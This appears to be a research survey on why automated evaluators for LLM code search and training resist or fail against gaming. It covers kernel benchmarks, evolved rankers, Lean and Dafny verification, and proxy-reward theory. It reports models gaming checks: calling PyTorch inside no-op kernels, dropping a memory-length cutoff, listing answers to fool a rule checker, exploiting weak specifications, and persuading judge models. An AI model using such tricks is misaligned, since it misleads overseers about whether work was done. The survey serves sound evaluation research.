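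*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model to users, then measures how long users would wait and whether the model's answers are still accurate. These measurements are closer to what engineers want than the speed of a kernel in isolation. Postponing a kernel's work doesn't improve its result, because the user still has to wait for that work to finish. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

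A program can also be fast and correct without doing the computation in the kernel the model was asked to write. During reinforcement learning for *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), the model sometimes defined a kernel but never called it, or called PyTorch's own version and passed the result through a kernel that did nothing. The researchers caught such cases by analysing which parts of the code could run and by having a language model review the code.

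### Evolved rankings and caches

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a loop that first failed and then worked. The task is to rank hotels for people searching a travel site. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the hotels that people clicked or booked are near the top. A language model edits the code, and the evaluator uses that code to train a small ranking model, which it scores on 1,600 held-back searches. Candidates that crash, run too long or produce infinite values score zero, and an explanation of the failure goes into the next prompt.

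In the first campaign, the loop could change only the formula that the ranking model was trained to optimise, and scores rose steadily. The researchers then scored the winners on about 60,000 searches that the loop had never used. The best evolved formula beat its starting point by 0.0002, a difference well within chance. A random search with the same budget did as well or better, and ordinary tuning of the model's settings beat both.

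Most changes improved the score by less than 0.005, which was smaller than its margin of error of ±0.007 to ±0.009. A margin of ±0.008 means a standard deviation of about 0.004. By the bound for picking the highest score, the best of 50 equally good candidates could score above its true value by as much as 0.004 × √(2 ln 50), or about 0.011. The actual figure is probably lower, because all candidates are scored on the same searches and share some of the error. Scoring on 6,000 searches instead of 1,600 halved the noise and tripled the gain that remained on new data.

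For the second campaign, Patel and Patel let the loop change the whole system, including the information about each hotel and the choice of models. Before paying for any language-model calls, they required a hand-built candidate to show a gain of at least 2.5 times the noise. It did, but building it exposed some leaks. One came from a standard method that calculates a hotel's past booking rate without the current search, to avoid including the answer. Suppose a hotel appeared in ten searches and was booked in three. If the current search ended in a booking, the rate for the other nine is 2/9; if it didn't, the rate is 3/9. The ranking model can infer the answer from that difference. The leak lowered the score on new searches by 0.13, so the researchers let evolved code use booking data only through functions that calculate the rate from a separate group of searches.

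Three runs, costing about $10 each, all beat the tuned baseline on the 60,000 unused searches. The best did so by 0.0057 (95% interval 0.0041 to 0.0073), and roughly 70% of the gains seen during evolution carried over to the unused searches. The result still depended on fair tuning. With the full training data, a retuned baseline beat one of the evolved systems until that system was given the same settings. In the original 2013 competition, that system would have come 20th of 340 and the tuned baseline 30th, though the prompts included lessons that the competition's winners had published.

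Few projects run checks like these. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the projects had run a random search with an equal budget, or one that restarted from the original program every time. They also hadn't reported how much results varied between sessions on a sealed test set. The systems may still work, but readers can't tell from the published results how much evolution contributed.

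Yang and Shi ran the missing comparison on their own tasks, in 1,750 runs. Editing the best candidate so far gave held-out accuracy about 24 percentage points higher than always editing the original. On two public benchmarks they added later, the advantage was about 9 points. Most of their own tasks had hidden rules that the model could learn only from feedback, which favours building on earlier work. These results show that evolution can help, but EvoRank's first campaign shows that a gain can't be assumed.

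Comparing methods also takes more than one run of each. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) tested three search strategies with many starting points and budgets. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was best with forty. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) follows some of the audit's recommendations. It gave five recommender searches an hour of GPU time each and used the test set once, at the end. Its own method beat one rival by 0.0050, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0101. That interval reflects differences between users, so it doesn't show how much the result might change in a second search session.

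Some failures in this family are plain exploits. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. One edit removed the few characters that cut the list of kept items to the allowed length, so the program kept everything and got a very high score. The evaluator now checks length first and rejects any output that breaks the rules before it measures quality. In all 12 settings that discarded at least three quarters of the memory, the final rule beat the comparable methods they tested. But the last search started from a hand-written program that already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only about 0.2. Most of the progress came from people redesigning what the loop could change.

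### Bugs and overfitting

The memory rule that kept everything and the first hotel formulas both had misleading scores, for different reasons. The memory rule exploited a missing check. The hotel formulas were scored correctly on the evaluator's 1,600 searches, but the loop had selected formulas that happened to suit those searches, which is called overfitting. New test cases expose overfitting, but they would not have exposed the missing check, because the memory rule would have scored well on any text.

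| Candidate | Result on new test cases from the same source | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel that does nothing | Still passes | Clearing the memory first |
| Memory rule that keeps everything | Still scores high | Counting what it keeps |
| ReLU kernel that returns its input | Still passes | Negative inputs |
| Evolved hotel formula | Gain disappears | The new cases themselves |

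The ReLU kernel falls between the two. The test inputs came from too narrow a range. The comparison code had no bug, and more random numbers between 0 and 1 would not have helped.

Ordinary overfitting is cheap to control if test cases are cheap. Suppose a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, and the evaluator tries n random ones. The program passes them all with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Among N programs, the chance that any program this bad passes is at most

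N(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a million programs and an ε of 1%, about 1,850 tests keep this chance below 1%. A thousand times as many programs would need only about 700 more tests.

The calculation assumes that the programs existed before anyone drew the tests. A loop that reuses its tests every round breaks this assumption, which is why EvoRank's sealed searches were so valuable. The formula also does not protect against bugs, or against errors on inputs the source never produces.

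### Evaluators that a language model writes

Running a new test case can take hours or days. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how long different checks take. Verifying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Testing a fast-charging plan on a physical battery takes about four days to give even an early indication, and one large network simulation takes 11 to 27 hours.

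Predicting results with a model takes fewer resources than measuring them, but a long search will find the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on fluorescent protein sequences close to the natural one, then used its scores to guide a search. As the search moved away from familiar sequences, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern with reward models.

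Janus keeps revising the evaluators it uses to predict how well designs will do. A language model writes candidate evaluators as programs, using what it knows about the subject, and Janus fits their parameters to the real results so far. It prefers evaluators that rank the best known designs at the top, even if their average error is larger. When an evaluator recommends a design that then does badly, it has less influence on how similar designs are scored.

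The main safeguard is that these evaluators are used only to choose which designs to test next. A design must pass the full, resource-intensive evaluation before it can become a parent for later designs or count as the best so far. A bad evaluator therefore wastes tests, much as a bad estimate in AlphaProof wastes search time. Across five engineering tasks, Janus on average reached 99% of the baseline's final improvement with 59.1% fewer full evaluations. Those evaluations can themselves be simulations, as in the battery task, so they are only as reliable as the simulator.

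*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker basis for scoring. The researchers evolved programs that control a robot arm solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and others that do household tasks in a simulation. It is hard to tell from the final result of a long task which step went wrong, so a language model first wrote several evaluators that award partial credit. Each evaluator scored the same recorded attempts by the initial control program, and language models voted for the best evaluator. After a few rounds, the researchers froze the winner and used it to guide the whole search.

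The system recorded the actual success rate, but the search never used it. The frozen protein predictor had the same arrangement, though here there was an extra weakness, because the judges had seen only the first program's behaviour. The evolved programs still succeeded more often than those from two earlier methods, including with new objects and rooms, and one ran on a physical robot arm. Evaluators that hadn't gone through the rounds of voting failed in both domains. Because the success rate was a separate measure of the goal, the researchers would have noticed if the programs had merely learned to collect partial credit.

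### Training against partial checkers

Researchers disagree about how training on an imperfect checker's verdicts affects a model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, training is robust to the checker's mistakes, and any gaming comes from the original model. In the second, training amplifies the gaming. There is good evidence for both accounts.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that determines which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested whether the rule gave the right answer for every train in the problem. A model could therefore pass by listing the answers for individual trains ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east"). Some answers disguised the list as a rule about particular named cars.

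To detect this, the researchers gave every train and car a new name and left colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Out of 1,000 problems, GPT-5 used such a shortcut on 4 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano on 368. GPT-5 mini used one on no problems at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, because models they believe had no such training never took shortcuts. That comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail and two Olmo 3 models that had this training also took no shortcuts. A later version with more of this training, however, took 13.

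The training experiment is much stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one trained with the original checker and one with the stricter renaming check. For about 250 steps, the first copy's reward matched what the renaming check would have given. The two scores then diverged, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero throughout.

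In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) made a similar comparison with ordinary programming exercises and got a very different result. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests, about three per exercise, and another on a separate set averaging 105 per exercise, and preregistered the main analyses. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the audited false accepts were real bugs. Yet on new exercises the models trained with more tests were only 0.2 points better, and the analysis made a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

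False accepts also didn't become more common during training. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching a new trick. The results probably differ because a single strategy, listing trains, works on every train problem, whereas the wrong programs had little in common. In the largest group Zhang examined, all 55 were different. Zhang's models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps, so a stronger model might still find something that works across exercises.

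The training record won't reveal which of these is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete training record doesn't help detect wrong answers that the checker accepted. Someone has to check some of the answers independently, and the paper shows how to use such audits to correct the training. Engineers can also look for faults in the checker before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model, and the exercises where the weak tests passed wrong programs were largely those that later produced false rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the checker with automatically generated inputs.

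### Replacing a sampled check with an exact one

Few experiments change only how exact the check is. The cleanest is the decimal arithmetic study by Egashira and colleagues, where a correct checker led to 85.6% accuracy and one that accepted a magic word led to 0.6%, but the researchers had planted that fault. Helff and colleagues' renaming check closes a loophole that arose naturally, but it isn't exact, because a convoluted rule could still single out each train by its colours and lengths. Both of Zhang's test sets are samples, so neither is an exact check.

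A stricter check therefore greatly changes what a model learns when the model can find a general trick, and perhaps changes it very little otherwise. It makes the scores more accurate in both cases, which was almost the only benefit in Zhang's experiment.

An exact check for GPU code would prove that a kernel gives acceptable output for every permitted input. It would have ruled out the fake ReLU but not the slow PyTorch setting, which distorted more of the KernelBench results than the narrow tests did. People would still have to choose a fair baseline for measuring speed.

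## Which properties of the evaluator made gaming hard?

Gaming seems to have been hard mainly because the evaluator gave no credit for anything it couldn't verify, the candidate couldn't interfere with the evaluator, and someone other than the proposer wrote the requirement. Keeping the checker small and letting outsiders recheck results mainly helped people find mistakes. This conclusion comes from comparing cases. No public experiment seems to have varied these properties one at a time, and some rival explanations are partly true.

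### Older ideas about checking untrusted work

Computer scientists worked out most of these properties long before language models. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn conceived in 1968, as the first working theorem prover. The de Bruijn criterion, named after him, requires a proof assistant to produce finished proofs that a small, independent program can check. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) points out that a sceptic can write this checker and then needs to trust only the checker and the logic.

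Paulson contrasts this with a design by Robin Milner, whose computer had too little memory to store long proofs. Milner's system, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each proof step and then discarded it. It kept theorems in a protected data type, and programs could create values of that type only by applying the rules of logic to the axioms. This design can be just as sound, but it leaves no proof for anyone to recheck.

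*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) applies a similar idea to ordinary software. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a witness, which is evidence a simple program can check. Suppose the question is whether a graph's points can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. The witness is such a colouring if the answer is yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of edges if it is no, since the colours would have to alternate around the loop and clash at the end. To check the answer, the user doesn't need to know why every graph without a two-colouring contains such a loop.

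Mehlhorn and a colleague adopted this approach for LEDA, their library of algorithms, after releasing a faulty program despite extensive testing. One LEDA program for pairing up points in a graph has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Writing the checkers also exposed unstated assumptions. McConnell and colleagues warn that a checker must use the original input, because a faulty program could have altered its copy. They also warn against checking only that a sorting program's output is in order, the mistake that let an empty list pass the sorting test.

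*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way to run programs from suppliers who might be hostile. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must attach a proof that the program obeys it. The owner's software works out from the program exactly what the proof has to establish, so the supplier can't substitute an easier statement. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

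Necula tested this on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and choose which network data an application receives. Because the check happened before the program ran, the filters could be hand-written machine code, which ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the usual interpreted language. The policy covered only safe use of memory, so a filter that chose the wrong data could still pass.

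### Eight candidate properties

Each of these properties blocks a different kind of exploit:

- The check decides the requirement for every input, which leaves no untested case to exploit. Comparing 4,096 coefficients proves a matrix multiplication scheme correct for all matrices, but KernelBench's narrow range of test inputs let a fake ReLU kernel pass.
- Doubt counts against the candidate, so a search gains nothing from cases the evaluator can't measure. The sofa evaluator counted only the parts that provably stayed in the corridor, whereas GenProg's gave full marks when the answer files were missing.
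- The evaluator judges only the finished object, so nobody has to trust the search. Lean's kernel checks a proof term regardless of which tactics built it, while DeepSeek's script relied on Lean's messages and accepted proofs that never reached the kernel.
- The candidate arrives as inert data and can't alter the evaluator. Comparator exports a proof as plain data before checking it, but some GPU kernels replaced the function that was timing them.
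- Someone other than the proposer fixes the requirement beforehand, which prevents the proposer from making the task easier. EUREKA's proofs had to match the original statements, but a Lean file that supplies its own definitions can change what a theorem means.
- The trusted base is small, so there are fewer places for bugs and people can inspect them all. LEDA's 26-line checker is an example, while the bogus Fermat proof from Trail of Bits exploited a string function outside Lean's kernel.
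- Other people can repeat the check with independent software. Nanoda caught all six of the Lean kernel bugs that the search with OpenAI turned up, whereas lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because it had copied the official kernel's method.
- Nothing in the evaluator can be persuaded. No message can change the number of edges in a graph, but AlphaEvolve's programs talked the language models in the guards puzzle out of their roles.

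*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows how to change a theorem's meaning with two lines of Lean. One makes the plus sign mean multiplication, and the other states and proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this because 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiles and passes a fresh replay and an axiom check, and Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Rute wrote this as a demonstration, and there is no known case of an AI system using the trick.

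The table compares six evaluators. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Property | Cap sets and matrix schemes | First polygon score | Guards puzzle | DeepSeek's training check | Comparator with nanoda, July 2026 | Original KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the requirement for every input | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Doubt counts against the candidate | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
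| Judges only the finished object | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Candidate arrives as inert data | partly | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Someone else fixes the requirement | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Small trusted base | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Others can repeat the check | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Nothing to persuade | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
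| Gamed? | no known case | yes | yes | yes | a false proof could pass by using two bugs | yes |

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are rated "partly" for inert data because they have to run generated code to get an object, though the object is plain data. DeepSeek's researchers supplied the theorems, but their script evidently didn't check that Lean had stored them.

### Which properties are necessary?

AlphaEvolve exploited the first polygon scorer by submitting an ordinary list of points whose distances were only almost equal, which the code accepted. Better isolation would not have helped, because AlphaEvolve never touched the evaluator. Lean has the opposite weakness. Its kernel applies exact rules, but it can't protect a training script that never calls it or a reader who misunderstands the theorem. An exact check therefore still needs isolation and an independently written requirement.

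An evaluator doesn't have to be exact if its errors all go against the candidate. The evaluator for the three-dimensional sofa had this property, so although it probably underestimated the sofa's volume, it could never report a false record. A tolerance that favours the candidate is dangerous even when it is tiny.

Only the components that decide whether to accept a candidate need to be immune to persuasion. If AlphaProof's neural network misjudges an odd-looking proof state, the system wastes some search time, but Lean still decides whether to accept the proof. Language models can similarly suggest or rank candidates without weakening the final check.

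Judging only the finished object usually makes gaming harder, but sometimes the method matters too. For example, a generated GPU kernel can give correct output by calling PyTorch's own version, so a benchmark meant to test whether a model can write the kernel itself has to check how the program gets its answer.

A small trusted base and independent rechecking help because checkers have bugs in practice. Neither is logically necessary, since a large checker without bugs would be as sound as a small one, and Edinburgh LCF left no proofs to recheck. Comparator had every property in the table in July 2026, and a false proof could still get through. Its small size made the faulty code easier to find, and a second kernel meant an attacker needed a second bug.

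### When is a proxy reward safe to optimise?

As Skalse and colleagues proved, useful safe proxies don't exist when a system may choose any random mixture of actions.

Their cleaning robot example shows why. The proxy that gives one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen, is safe only if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Suppose instead that one robot always cleans just the attic, and another cleans the whole house 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing.

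| Behaviour | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean everything 40% of the time | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The owner is better off with the second robot, but the proxy ranks the first one higher.

The simplest version of the general proof also uses mixtures. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best by both and another is worst by both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every value in between on each reward. Any other policy has the same true reward as one mixture and the same proxy reward as another. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards are hackable. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if the two mixtures are always the same, which means it ranks all policies as the true reward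 does. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum.

A finite list of policies does allow safe proxies that differ from the true reward, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem needs one more condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. The paper also covers simulators, where the reward may be right but the simulated world is slightly wrong. With a large set of policies, reversals are again almost unavoidable, and even a finite list doesn't guarantee that a safe simulator exists other than a perfect or useless one.

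Lean's verdicts are also hackable under the strict definition that Skalse and colleagues use. Suppose one prover always writes correct proofs that take too long to check, while another writes correct proofs that check quickly half the time and nonsense otherwise. Switching from the first to the second raises the acceptance rate from 0 to 50% but lowers the rate of correct proofs from 100% to 50%.

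This reversal does little harm because a sound evaluator gives a different guarantee. Let R(y) be 1 if the evaluator accepts candidate y, and let c(y) be 1 if y is correct. Soundness means that R(y) ≤ c(y) for every y. Taking averages over everything a policy π produces gives

J_R(π) ≤ J_c(π).

If 80% of a prover's attempts pass the checker, at least 80% are correct. The rate of correct proofs can't fall below the acceptance rate, however hard training pushes the acceptance rate up.

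Software tests often reverse the inequality, because they pass every correct program and some broken ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses this case. If the tests accept a share p of programs, and a share q of the accepted ones are wrong, the share of correct programs is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but the share of correct programs falls from 45% to 42%.

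*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking that fits practical concerns better. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward for some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A sound checker is not hackable by this definition if the highest-scoring prover gets every proof accepted, since all of those proofs must be correct.

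### Were the proposers too weak to find flaws?

FunSearch used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones, according to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce. Perhaps its evaluators had flaws that a better model would have found. Lean's history gives this possibility some support, because people found a cluster of kernel bugs in 2026 once models were strong enough to help them look.

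But weak proposers have gamed plenty of evaluators. GenProg used random edits, and the DeepSeek model whose false proofs Vamshi and Yang removed has only 7 billion parameters. Weakness also can't explain the cap set result, because even a stronger proposer couldn't make an invalid set of 512 vectors pass a correct pairwise check unless it broke into the computer running it. The proposer's weakness is therefore a plausible explanation for Lean's kernel but a poor one for the finite mathematical checks.

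To test it, researchers could plant several bugs of varying difficulty in a copy of Lean's kernel and give models of different strengths the same plausible but false statements to prove. Rechecking the accepted proofs with a repaired kernel would identify the false accepts. Planted bugs would be better than the real ones from 2026 because newer models may have read about those. If only the strongest models got false proofs accepted, much of Lean's good record would be due to the weakness of earlier provers.

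### Did a narrow format keep them from cheating?

FunSearch's language model wrote one short function inside a fixed program, so it had few ways to interfere with anything else. Skalse and colleagues' theory supports this explanation. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation, unless people give up optimising rewards.

In Lean, the format of submissions probably mattered a great deal. According to de Moura, the Collatz bug and those found with OpenAI's help were all reachable only through metaprogramming (writing code that controls or extends Lean itself). A prover restricted to ordinary proof steps could not have used them, however capable it was. Rute's fake addition also needs a line outside the proof.

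Other exploits didn't need unusual freedom. The bunched polygon was a list of coordinates, and DeepSeek's false proofs used standard tactics. Proof-carrying code shows that a narrow format isn't the only option, because Necula accepted arbitrary machine code as long as it came with a proof. But he tested the method on a few hand-written programs, without a long search for ways to break the checker.

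An experiment could let one group of provers write full Lean files and restrict another to proof steps, using the same model, statements and planted bugs for both. Some of the bugs should be reachable from both formats, because otherwise the restricted group would be certain to look safer.

### Did researchers choose problems that were easy to check?

Researchers chose problems that suited automatic checkers, often openly. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark of problems that are hard to solve but have deterministic checkers. Most of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried ask for bounds on a number, and often only one of the two bounds suited AlphaEvolve. For example, a valid cap set with 512 points proves that the largest has at least 512, but proving that no larger one exists requires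 an argument about every possible set.

Certificates are fairly common in computer science. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms in 2010, and they proved that any deterministic program can produce some kind of witness with little extra computation if it has a formal proof of correctness, which is a big assumption. They also showed that no fully certifying algorithm exists for reporting the output of a program that the user promises will eventually stop. An ordinary algorithm can simply run the program, but a certifying one would also have to recognise when the promise was false, and no algorithm can always do that.

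Selection therefore explains why these projects had such good evaluators, but not why AlphaEvolve gamed some of them and not others. On the polygon problem, AlphaEvolve produced fake solutions with the first score but not with the repaired one. The problem and the system stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the score mattered, although it was not a controlled experiment because the team could have changed other things between runs.

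The larger uncertainty is how often people can build an evaluator like this. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), mathematicians still had to design scores that reflected the intended mathematics and prove that patterns from the test cases held generally. To estimate how often this is possible, researchers could draw open problems at random from a published list, before anyone considers how to check them, and ask experts to write an evaluator for each. The share of evaluators that resisted gaming under a determined search would be a much fairer estimate than the record on problems people chose themselves.

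### Did people hide the exploits?

People repaired many evaluators before publishing their results. The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study often stopped a trial run and changed the set-up. A reader who sees only the final evaluator can easily overestimate how well the first one worked.

Georgiev and colleagues partly corrected this by describing the exploits and aiming to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. Few other projects have published anything comparable. Some exploits may also have gone unnoticed, as DeepSeek's nearly did.

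No one can tell from the training loop's records how many wrong answers the evaluator accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* compares two situations with the same model, problems and evaluator. Every accepted answer is correct in the first, while some are wrong in the second. Since the evaluator gives the same verdicts in both, training proceeds the same way and produces the same records.

Selective publication affects estimates of how often gaming happens, but not whether a published cap set is valid. However many failed evaluators came before it, anyone can recheck its vectors, but outsiders can't recheck a reported speedup if the code or test data are private.

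A preregistered experiment could test several explanations together. Researchers would start with problems that have an exact checker, such as matrix multiplication schemes, and keep that checker hidden. They would randomly assign each run an exact or approximate evaluator, with or without isolation, and a weak or strong model. They would fix each evaluator before its run began and publish every accepted candidate with the hidden checker's verdict. If the approximate evaluators were gamed even by weak models in isolation, while the exact ones held up against strong models, that would be good evidence that exactness made gaming hard. If false accepts depended mostly on the model, the past record would be much less reassuring about future systems.

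## How far do these properties carry over to open-ended agent tasks?

These properties carry over fairly well to software that comes with a formal specification, and less well to tasks where people struggle to say in advance what counts as success. An agent can work in a sandbox on almost any task, and someone other than the agent can nearly always write its instructions. An exact check is much harder to keep, because no program can decide whether a research idea is worth a year's work or whether customers will still be happy with a website next month.

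### Proving that a program is correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what a function must achieve in an `ensures` clause, and the verifier tries to prove that the code achieves it for every permitted input. Lean can do the same for programs written in Lean. In both languages, the proof shows only that the code meets the stated requirement, so its usefulness depends on how well that requirement captures what the programmer wants.

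Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. Call its answer r, and consider what three possible clauses allow for the list 5, 3, 7:

- "r is at least 0" allows the function to return 0.
- "r is at least as large as every number in the list" allows it to add up the absolute values and return 15.
- "r is at least as large as every number in the list, and r is in the list" allows only 7.

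Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the first clause to show how a verified program can do the wrong job. They also measured how much verification meant in practice by having Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval exercises in Dafny, following another team's published method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification.

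The model was not gaming anything. The example in its prompt contained tests instead of an `ensures` clause, and Dafny assumes such tests pass rather than proving that they do. Acceptance therefore showed little more than that the program would finish and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list. The 1.9% figure is a little strict, since a clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, but a program with no `ensures` clause has no stated result to prove.

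Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose clauses don't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, and 14.8% failed on another. The most likely reason is that the specifications, which a language model also wrote, left out part of the exercise. Faulty tests or a bad translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of the failures.

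Training on weak specifications produces gaming. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded open models for Dafny programs that passed the verifier. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After he removed the vulnerable tasks, a new run raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. That run also let the models revise their work after seeing the verifier's messages, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the first gain came from gaming. Exploiting a given specification is also a different failure from writing an easier theorem and proving that.

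### Protecting and testing a specification

Stopping a model from changing the task is the easier half of the problem. Models asked to add proof annotations to existing programs sometimes changed the programs too, for example by giving a variable a different starting value. *DafnyPro* (2026) strips out the annotations and checks that the remaining code is identical to the original. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a similar check that rejects a program if any clause of its specification is missing or different. Both comparisons are exact and serve the same purpose as comparator does for Lean theorems.

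Checking whether the original specification was any good takes other methods. For *AxDafny* (2026), researchers wrote 250 specifications for competition problems with a language model's help. They tried to verify dummy programs that always returned a constant or an empty answer, and none passed in the 234 cases where the test applied. A language model also compared the specifications with the original problems and flagged 14 mismatches, which the researchers corrected.

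A dummy program would expose the clause "r is at least 0", because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. It would not expose the second clause, because no constant is at least as large as every number in every list. A negative test would expose the second clause by checking whether the specification rejects a wrong answer, such as 15 for the list 5, 3, 7. *SpecRL* (2026) uses negative tests to reward models for writing stronger specifications. But these tests are samples too, so a specification can reject every wrong answer someone thought of and still allow others.

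People can also read the specification, though this gets harder as the software becomes more realistic. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the median specification is 16 lines in DafnyBench, a collection of mostly small programs, and 117 lines in SWE-Proof, which has 500 tasks based on real software projects.

### Properties that every program should have

Some properties don't need a new specification for each program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, such as never misusing memory, from rules specific to one program, such as letting each voter vote only once. Thousands of projects can share the definition of a universal property, so people have more chances to notice a mistake in it.

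This made a very large project possible in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program crash.

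The proofs are about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files. The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, so code compiled for other processors needs its own proofs.

A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, a compression program could turn every file into the same few bytes without misusing any memory. To rule that out, someone has to specify what compression should do. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, follows an existing published standard, but most software has no such standard.

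### Modelling what surrounds the program

A proof about software also depends on assumptions about everything the software interacts with. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several processes share. Before proving anything, an engineer has to decide whether the computer can run out of memory, which operations another process can interrupt, and whether items must leave the queue in the order they arrived. A proof that assumes memory never runs out gives no assurance about what happens if it does. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard this is, but their evidence comes from other people's tests.

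In one case, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. An engineer can run a formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results, which catches some mistakes but doesn't prove that the two always agree.

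Modelling is easier when people designed the whole environment. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a new virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Over six months, AI agents built a Lean model of how the machine executes its instructions, and the work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about its core library. The tools the agents built also helped find an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money. The model can cover every instruction because a virtual machine has a fixed list of them, but nobody has such a list for a hospital or a stock market.

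### Looking for bugs, with and without a crash

An agent that looks for memory errors doesn't need a specification of the whole program. If it claims that a file crashes an image viewer, anyone can check by opening the file. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported more than 500 serious vulnerabilities that Claude had found in open-source software. The team concentrated on memory errors because a crash, or a tool that monitors memory use, can confirm them.

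One bug was in CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, which assumed that compressed data is never larger than the original. The compression method occasionally inserts an extra code, which let Claude construct an image whose data grew when compressed and overflowed the space set aside for it. A person can confirm the overflow without following Claude's reasoning, much as Lean's kernel can check a proof regardless of how it was found.

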